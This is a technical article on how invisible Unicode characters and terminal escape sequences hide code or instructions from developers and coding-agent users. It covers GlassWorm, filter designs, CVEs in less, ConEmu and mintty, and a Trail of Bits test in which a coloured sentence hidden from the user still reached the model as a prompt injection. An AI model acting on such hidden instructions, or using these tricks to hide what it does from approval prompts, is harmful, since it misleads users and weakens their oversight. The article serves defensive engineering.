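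GlassWorm, malicious software discovered in October 2025, spread through extensions for VS Code. It stole developers' passwords for GitHub and the package site npm and used them to infect more packages and extensions. SecurityWeek reports that its code looked like blank lines to reviewers because GlassWorm hid it with variation selectors, another group of invisible characters. These normally choose between two forms of the character before them.

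JavaScript can't run variation selectors, so a program that hides code in them also needs visible code to decode it. A reviewer who can't see the hidden code may still notice that an extension converts apparently empty text into code and runs it.

iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions* counted seven infected extensions on Open VSX, an open-source extension marketplace, with more than 10,700 downloads. Endor Labs' *Invisible Threats and the Blind Spots of Security* later put the downloads at over 35,000. A download count is not a count of victims, since it can include updates and automated copies. Open VSX responded by adding a security scan when developers publish an extension, according to Techzine. The campaign outlived that change: Boychenko (2026), in *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders*, linked two more malicious extensions to it in October 2026,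 with thousands of installations between them.

GlassWorm attacked developers' computers directly and didn't need a model to read anything. It matters to users of coding agents because an agent may choose and install packages, and a person who checks its choice by looking at the code can miss invisible text.

Most attackers don't use these techniques. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) examined 6,420 malicious packages and found that 80.3% used no evasion technique. Hidden instructions are also rare in malicious agent skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for a particular job. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) found 632 vulnerabilities in 157 malicious skills. Only 16 of the vulnerabilities (2.5%) were hidden instructions, and that count includes instructions in ordinary comments as well as invisible characters. The counts may be low partly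 because scanners miss some cases, but plain text seems to work well enough for most attackers.

### What removing the characters would break

The obvious remedy is to delete every character that could mislead. *enclawed* (2026) describes a security layer for AI assistants that comes close to this for two of the groups. Before outside text reaches the model, the layer removes bidirectional override and isolate characters and the common zero-width characters, including the joiner and non-joiner.

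Removing invisible characters does little harm to English text, but it can change words in Persian. UTS 55 gives the example of *be-ruz*, "update", which becomes the name Behrooz without the zero-width non-joiner in the middle. Several Indian scripts and many emoji also use joiners. The emoji for a woman working at a computer consists of a woman, a joiner and a laptop, and if a filter removes the joiner, it appears as two separate emoji. The flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales use tag characters, and without them each appears as a plain black flag.

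Bidirectional controls are needed for sentences that mix scripts. One example in UTS 55 is an Arabic sentence that says YouTube is a subsidiary of Google, with both company names in Latin letters. If the display ignores the directional characters, the sentence appears to say that Google is a subsidiary of YouTube. The same error occurs in an editor that replaces the controls with visible symbols but drops their effect, so the Unicode Consortium wants editors to show the symbols and keep the effect.

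Removing bidirectional controls also doesn't fully solve the problem. Another of the standard's examples is a loop that seems to run through the Hebrew alphabet from first letter to last. The stored order is the reverse, so the loop does nothing. The line contains no bidirectional controls; the Hebrew letters alone rearrange how it is displayed.

UTS 55 therefore spreads the work over several kinds of tool:

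| Who | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Designers of programming languages | Recognise the same line endings as editors do, and allow direction marks between the parts of a statement |
| Developers of editors and review tools | Lay out each part of the code separately, and offer a way to show invisible characters |
| Developers of compilers and checking tools | Warn when two different names look the same, or when a control's effect spreads beyond its comment or string |

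The advice on line endings covers a trick that uses no bidirectional controls. Many editors display Unicode's line separator character as a new line, but some compilers don't recognise it as one. An instruction placed after this character in a comment can then appear on its own line while the compiler treats it as part of the comment.

For look-alikes, the standard advises against marking every letter that resembles an English one. A Russian programmer would get warnings on nearly every line and turn them off, even though people who switch between keyboards are the most likely to type a look-alike by accident. Comparing whole names avoids this problem. Rust's compiler, for example, warns if two different names in a package look alike. Names that mix alphabets are often legitimate, such as HTTPЗапрос ("HTTP request") in a Russian program.

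The Unicode Consortium says that tools should not prohibit bidirectional controls, while Boucher and Anderson (2023), in *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, want languages to forbid unterminated ones in comments and strings. But both want to stop these controls from affecting the surrounding code, and both would allow a Hebrew comment whose controls affect only the comment itself.

UTS 55, a standard for source code, acknowledges that a terminal showing a few lines of code can't determine where each comment or string begins. An agent preparing an approval prompt, however, knows which part is the command and which part is its own wording. It can mark invisible characters in the command, just as it should mark control characters, and also identify each non-English letter. A shell command seldom needs a tag character or a right-to-left override, so it would be reasonable to refuse one that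 contains either outside a file name or quoted text. Applying the same rule to a user's conversation would damage messages in Persian, so the agent should leave that text alone.

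## How filters work and where they have failed

An agent that prints outside text needs a filter between that text and the terminal. The filter has to stop hostile instructions without spoiling harmless output, such as a coloured test report or a moving progress bar. The five main designs range from a simple check for a single character to a filter that has to interpret everything a terminal would.

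### One progress line through five filters

A build tool might print the line below. It shows "50%", returns to the start of the line, erases it and prints "ok" in green.

```
35 30 25   0D   1B  5B 4B   1B  5B 33 32 6D   6F 6B   1B  5B 30 6D   0A
5  0  %    CR   ESC [  K    ESC [  3  2  m    o  k    ESC [  0  m    LF
```

The simplest filter replaces each escape character with a placeholder, such as a question mark. Visible encoding turns every control character except tab and line feed into printable symbols. In caret notation, which `cat -v` uses, escape becomes `^[` and carriage return becomes `^M`.

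Pattern-based stripping deletes any text that has the form of an escape sequence. The version in the table deletes all CSI sequences. An allow-list instead lets a few approved sequences through and blocks the rest. The one in the table allows colours, tabs and line feeds, and encodes everything else visibly.

The fifth design carries out all the instructions on a virtual screen in memory, then draws the result on the real screen using its own instructions.

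| Filter | What the person finally sees | Original controls that still work |
|---|---|---|
| None | ok (in green) | All |
| Placeholder for the escape character | `?[K?[32mok?[0m` | Carriage return, line feed |
| Caret notation | `50%^M^[[K^[[32mok^[[0m` | Line feed |
| Stripping of CSI sequences | `ok%` | Carriage return, line feed |
| Allow-list | `50%^M^[[Kok` (with "ok" in green) | Colours, line feed |
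| Parsing and redrawing | ok (in green) | None |

The stripping filter produced a false result even though no attacker was involved, because it deleted the escape sequence that erases the line but left the carriage return. Caret notation shows every control character as visible text, but a tool that updates its progress hundreds of times would produce one very long line.

Johann Rehberger, who wrote *Terminal DiLLMa*, built caret notation into his test program and published functions for it in Python and Go. On Embrace The Red, he recommends encoding control characters in a model's output by default, with an option to turn this off for programs that need them. This default is sensible because a developer who forgets the option will see ugly text but won't introduce a security flaw.

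Redrawing gives the best-looking result but needs the most code, and that code processes hostile input. Leadbeater's paper on dgl.cx describes a short sequence that made iTerm2 repeat one character two billion times and run out of memory. iTerm2's developer has since fixed the fault. Xterm once had a similar fault, where a missing limit on repetition in its picture format could crash the program. An agent that interprets terminal output therefore has to limit how much work one instruction can cause.

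### ConEmu and the incomplete list

ConEmu, a terminal emulator for Windows, had the variant of the window-title flaw in which the reply could include control characters. OSV's *CVE-2022-46387* (2023) gives it a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and lists ConEmu up to version 220807 as affected, along with older versions of Cmder, a package that includes ConEmu.

The first fix blocked only certain control characters in the reply. According to dgl.cx, it missed at least one that submits the current line in a line editor supplied with Cmder, so a command could still run without the user pressing Enter. NVD's *CVE-2023-39150* (2023) attributes the second flaw to an incomplete fix. This entry appeared in September 2023, less than six months after the first.

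ConEmu's developer would have needed to know how every line editor treats every control character to complete such a list, and users can reassign those characters. MITRE advises against relying only on lists of bad input because they are likely to miss something, "especially if the code's environment changes". OpenClaw's first filter for tool titles was similarly incomplete and recognised only some CSI sequences. PortSwigger's example of unsafe escaping covered punctuation but no control characters.

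The terminal emulator foot instead accepts a new window title only if every character is printable, so its developer doesn't need to know how any line editor handles unprintable characters. This rule would have closed both ConEmu gaps, but it would not make every reply safe, as kitty's flaws of 2026 showed.

### How less and terminals disagreed about a link

The program `less` displays long text one screen at a time, and Git uses it to show a project's history. With the `-R` option, `less` allows colours and clickable links but blocks other escape sequences. To apply this allow-list to links, `less` has to determine where each one ends.

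Before the fix for CVE-2022-46663, `less` recognised only a bell character, or an escape character followed by a backslash, as the end of a link. Most terminals also end the link at an escape character followed by anything else. If a link contained such a pair, the terminal went back to interpreting text and instructions while `less` was still copying what it treated as a web address. A forbidden sequence placed there could pass through the filter.

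Leadbeater (2023), in *CVE-2022-46663*, attributed the flaw to "incorrect terminal state machine handling". The state machine here is the part of a program that tracks how far it has got through a sequence. In his demonstration, the hidden sequence was a query for the terminal's version. `less` received the reply as keystrokes that scrolled the text up and down, so it printed the query again and the cycle repeated.

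That was only a nuisance, but the same gap could be more serious when combined with a terminal flaw. Git for Windows uses the emulator mintty by default, and mintty then had the status-request flaw that xterm's developers had fixed years earlier. Leadbeater found that a hostile commit message, the note a programmer attaches to a change, could run a program when somebody typed `git log`. The developers of `less` and mintty have fixed both flaws.

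The fix for `less` changed only a few lines. *End OSC8 hyperlink on invalid embedded escape sequence* (Nudelman, 2022) made the program treat an escape character inside a link as an error unless a backslash follows it. The change is dated October 7, 2022, four months before Leadbeater's public notice, and no public release of `less` included it when the notice appeared. As with iTerm2 in 2026, anyone who read the source code could learn of the flaw before most users had the fix.

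Terminals have followed different rules for ending a link. In *Support C1 CSI (0x9B)*, Koblinger (2014) compared xterm with VTE, the library behind many Linux terminals. Xterm ended a device-control string at any escape character, while VTE ended it only at a complete terminator in the same form, one character or two, as the start of the sequence. A filter that copied either terminal's rule would have misjudged where some strings ended in the other.

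Leadbeater compares error handling in terminals with error handling in HTML. The HTML standard specifies exactly how browsers should treat malformed text, because differences between browsers can let attackers insert scripts. The terminal standards don't specify how to handle errors, so he asks emulator developers to follow the VT100's documented behaviour.

An agent's developer can't wait for every emulator to do that. It is safer to allow only links that all terminals would read the same way. The agent can extract the address and label, reject both if either contains a control character, and otherwise write a new link itself. The Claude HUD plugin needed much the same check before it built its links.

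### Instructions without an escape character

Trail of Bits suggested replacing every byte with the value 1B, "since all escape sequences recognized by modern terminals start with that byte". But Leadbeater had already found that VTE-based terminals, kitty and WezTerm accepted C1 controls in UTF-8 text by default. An instruction that starts with a C1 control may contain no 1B byte.

This is still true of at least some terminals. The *Escape Sequences* page of WezTerm's current documentation says that the emulator acts on C1 controls encoded as UTF-8, but not on the single raw bytes. *Beware these characters in a terminal* (BASHing data 2, June 2025) reported a test of sakura, an emulator based on VTE. The test placed each control character between the letters AB and CD. Eleven of the 32 C1 controls changed what appeared on the screen, and five of those hid all the following text, including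 the line break.

Xterm ignored the C1 controls in the same test, as Moy and colleagues say it should, and so did the text console. Replacing 1B therefore protects xterm users but not sakura users, even if both run the same agent.

Egmont Koblinger added support for C1 controls to VTE in 2014 because a user requested it on Ubuntu's bug tracker. In an early version, the terminal appeared to hang after receiving either of two C1 characters, because it was waiting for a terminator that never came. Koblinger later wrote on Launchpad that he thought he had come to regret adding the feature. He knew of one person who used C1 controls in VTE, and that person needed them with an older text encoding, not with UTF-8. VTE's main developer still wanted to keep the feature.

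A filter should therefore handle C1 controls too, but it can't just delete every byte from 80 to 9F. UTF-8 stores the letter É as C3 89, and deleting the second byte would destroy it. Felker (2015), in *s/party/hack like it's 1999*, recommended converting the bytes to characters first and then testing whether each character is printable.

Felker also described a case that this does not prevent. UTF-8 stores the C1 control 9B as the two bytes C2 9B. It also uses C2 as the first byte of © and 9B as the last byte of Û. If two programs write these characters to the same terminal at once, their bytes can mix so that the C2 lands just before the 9B. The terminal then receives the start of an instruction, even though both programs sent only printable text.

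Felker saw no reasonable way for applications to prevent this, and wanted terminals to stop accepting C1 controls altogether. An attacker would need lucky timing, so the practical risk is probably small. An agent that runs several commands at once can avoid the problem among those commands if it collects each command's output separately and does all the writing to the terminal.

Leadbeater calls escaping only the escape character "a good compromise", but he also advises against using a terminal that accepts C1 controls for untrusted data. Users can follow that advice, but an agent's developer can't choose the user's terminal. Filtering C1 controls as well would break little, since hardly anyone sends them on purpose.

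Control characters in text files usually come from a failed conversion between encodings. BASHing data 2, a blog by a professional data auditor, reports finding almost all of them in files at one time or another. Deleting them would destroy evidence of the original letters, which is a good reason to encode them visibly instead.

### Backspace and carriage return

A filter that removes all escape sequences and C1 controls still leaves backspace and carriage return, and either can hide text by itself. In the sakura test, AB followed by a backspace and CD appeared as ACD, because the C overwrote the B. With a carriage return instead of the backspace, only CD was visible.

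Leadbeater considers it safest to print only characters that `isprint`, a standard C function, accepts as printable. He adds that this is usually too strict, since most programs need at least line breaks. `isprint` also checks one byte at a time, so a program that handles UTF-8 needs the whole-character version that Felker suggested.

Viewing text in `less` is also unreliable as a protection, because `less` processes backspaces when it displays text, and they can hide words, including in the output of `git diff`. An option makes `less` show the control characters, but it also marks every tab, and source code is full of tabs. According to dgl.cx, a newer option exempts tabs.

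A filter also can't reject every carriage return, because Windows text files end each line with a carriage return and a line feed. It can allow that pair and make any other carriage return visible. For a progress bar, the agent can instead treat the carriage return as an update and either print each new figure on its own line or show only the latest.

### The model's copy and the person's copy

An agent usually sends a command's output to both the screen and the model, so a filter on the screen doesn't change what the model reads. In Trail of Bits' test of Claude Code, removing the colour codes from the display would have revealed the white sentence to the user, but the model would still have read it. The user could then have stepped in, though perhaps only after the model had started to act on the instruction.

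An allow-list that accepts all colours would not have revealed the sentence, because it would have let white text through. The sequence that sets colours can also make text invisible, according to WezTerm's documentation, so the filter has to check the numbers inside a colour sequence as well as its type. Even black text disappears on a black background, so an agent that uses coloured output should choose the colours itself and make sure they contrast with the background.

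A filter can bring what the model reads closer to what the user sees by redrawing the raw output on a virtual screen and giving the model the result. Text that an attacker has overwritten then reaches neither the model nor the user. Letters in the background colour are still on the virtual screen, so a plain-text copy of it passes them to the model while the user sees a gap.

Filtering out control characters and escape sequences lets the person supervising the agent read the same words as the model, but it does not stop prompt injection, which works in plain words.

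Trail of Bits also proposed standard filtering libraries in the development kits for MCP, explicit guidelines for MCP clients that run in a terminal, and built-in detection of suspicious formatting. The filtering would have to run in the client, because a malicious developer can leave it out of a server, and an honest developer can't tell whether a server's text will be displayed in a terminal.

### What tmux, screen and mosh isolate

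Some users already have a redrawing filter without realizing it, because they run screen or tmux. These programs let a person keep several shell sessions open in one window and return to them later. To do this, they act as a terminal inside the terminal. They interpret each program's output, record the character and style at every screen position, and draw the result in the outer window.

In a comment on Launchpad, the developer explains why this process discards the original instructions. If a program makes a letter bold, screen must store the fact that it is bold so that it can redraw the letter after the user scrolls or reconnects. It does not need to store the sequence that made the letter bold. So if the program used a C1 control, screen sends the outer terminal an ordinary escape sequence instead.

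This isolation is incomplete, and Leadbeater calls it "a false sense of security". Screen has a passthrough sequence, whose contents it sends straight to the outer terminal without interpreting them. Tmux has one too, though it has been off by default since version 3.3. People use passthrough for features that the inner program doesn't support. For example, one terminal came with a script that used it to set the system clipboard from inside screen.

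The tmux change *Add an option (default off) to control the passthrough escape sequence* explains that "it is safer to forbid this by default". A later change replaced the switch with three settings, "off", "on" and "all", and kept "off" as the default. A user who turned passthrough on years ago for one feature may still have it on, in which case an agent running in that user's tmux session can't rely on tmux to contain its output.

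Turning off C1 controls in screen or tmux could expose the outer terminal to them. Felker warned in 2015 that if the outer terminal still had them turned on, screen or tmux would treat them as printable characters and pass them on, and the outer terminal would execute them.

Mosh, a replacement for SSH on slow connections, isolates the user's terminal better. It runs a terminal emulator on the server and sends the user's computer only the differences between one screen and the next. According to dgl.cx, the result is fully isolated from the user's terminal. Mosh's developers adopted this design mainly to reduce delays.

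All three programs reproduce a deceptive screen as it is, so if a backspace has hidden part of a command, the redrawn version hides it too. They mainly protect against sequences that would make the outer terminal do something besides drawing, such as replying to a query. The inner emulator can also have flaws, as xterm.js did until 2019, so a developer whose agent uses a ready-made terminal library has to keep that library up to date.

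### Testing terminals and filters

Leadbeater also meant the code of his public test server to be a shared record of past flaws, so that developers don't have to learn about each one from other projects' advisories. Such a record could have helped kitty, which fixed the status-request flaw in July 2023, more than fourteen years after xterm did, according to Softpedia's *What's new in kitty 0.34.1* (2024), a copy of the emulator's release notes. The same release fixed another unwanted echo, in kitty's file-transfer feature, where the check on supposedly safe text was too weak.

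A test suite built from known flaws can't find new kinds of flaws. It would probably have missed the iTerm2 flaw of April 2026, which depended on a feature that only iTerm2 had. The suite is still worth running because many of the published flaws repeated earlier ones.

To let automated test programs check what is on the screen, some terminals can report a checksum, a number calculated from the characters in a chosen area. A program that requests the checksum of one character at a time can work out the text. A compromised server could use this to read what was on the user's screen before they logged in. Few terminals support the feature, and those that do either ask the user first or have it switched off.

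Results also go out of date. In 2018 the blogger at BASHing data 2 found that one C1 control made two popular emulators produce a flood of stray characters and then hang. By 2025 the same control only hid the character after it, and the blogger did not know what had changed.

Developers can test a filter more thoroughly than a terminal, since they control the code and there are only 65 basic cases: 32 ordinary control characters, 32 C1 controls and the delete character. The sakura test is easy to adapt. A program puts each character between two known pieces of text, sends the line through every route the agent uses to print, and checks the output. Incomplete and malformed sequences also need tests, because `less` failed on a malformed link but not on a normal one.

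A filter that handles every dangerous character still fails if some text reaches the terminal without passing through it. OpenBSD's `tar` printed file names unescaped in error messages, and the OpenBSD shell did the same when it listed possible completions of a name. OpenBSD 7.4 fixed both. An agent's warnings, progress notices and Tab-completion file lists are similarly easy to overlook.

### Where each check belongs

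No single filter suits every destination, so the agent should keep the original bytes and prepare a separate version for each destination. If it cleaned the text on arrival and discarded the original, a file name might no longer match the real file. A tool's title is an exception because it exists only for people to read, so OpenClaw could safely clean it at the source.

| Destination | Suitable treatment | What it does not stop |
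|---|---|---|
| Model input | Visible encoding, or the redrawn screen for interactive programs | Instructions in plain words |
| Ordinary display | An allow-list with the agent's own colours, or redrawing | False statements in plain text |
| Approval prompt | Visible encoding of every control character, and no outside colours | A harmful command that looks reasonable |
| Log | Visible encoding before the agent writes the file | Harm from a program that decodes the log and prints it |
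| Terminal | No C1 controls in UTF-8, and no text chosen by the sender in replies | Overwriting with ordinary cursor movement |

Coding agents already use several of these methods. Gemini CLI redraws the output of interactive commands from snapshots, Claude Code writes some control characters in its JSON output as printable codes, and OpenClaw removes CSI sequences from tool titles. Each method protects a different route, so a developer who copies only one leaves other routes unprotected.

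When an agent reads a file, showing the model control characters in a visible encoding is better than deleting them, because the user may be asking about those characters, for example to repair a damaged file. The redrawn screen is better for a text editor or a system monitor, whose raw output is mostly commands that move the cursor. In either case, the agent should let the user see the same version that it gives the model.

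As Auto-GPT showed, the display filter has to run after the last decoding step. MITRE also warns against decoding the same input twice, since the second pass can create a dangerous character after the check. A few ugly symbols are acceptable in an approval prompt because the user has to judge the exact command.

An agent should encode control characters in log entries when it writes them because it can't control which program will open the file later. Python's built-in web server used to print control characters from visitors' requests in its log, which let a visitor hide entries even if the terminal had no flaw. If investigators might need the exact bytes, the agent can save them in a separate file that nobody is likely to open with `cat`.

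The terminal is the last place where text can be checked, and the only one that also covers text the agent never handled, such as a file the user displays after the agent has exited. Its developers have to support cursor movement, but they can restrict the replies it sends to programs and switch off features that few people use. The terminal foot, for example, has a setting that partly or fully blocks programs from using the clipboard through escape sequences.
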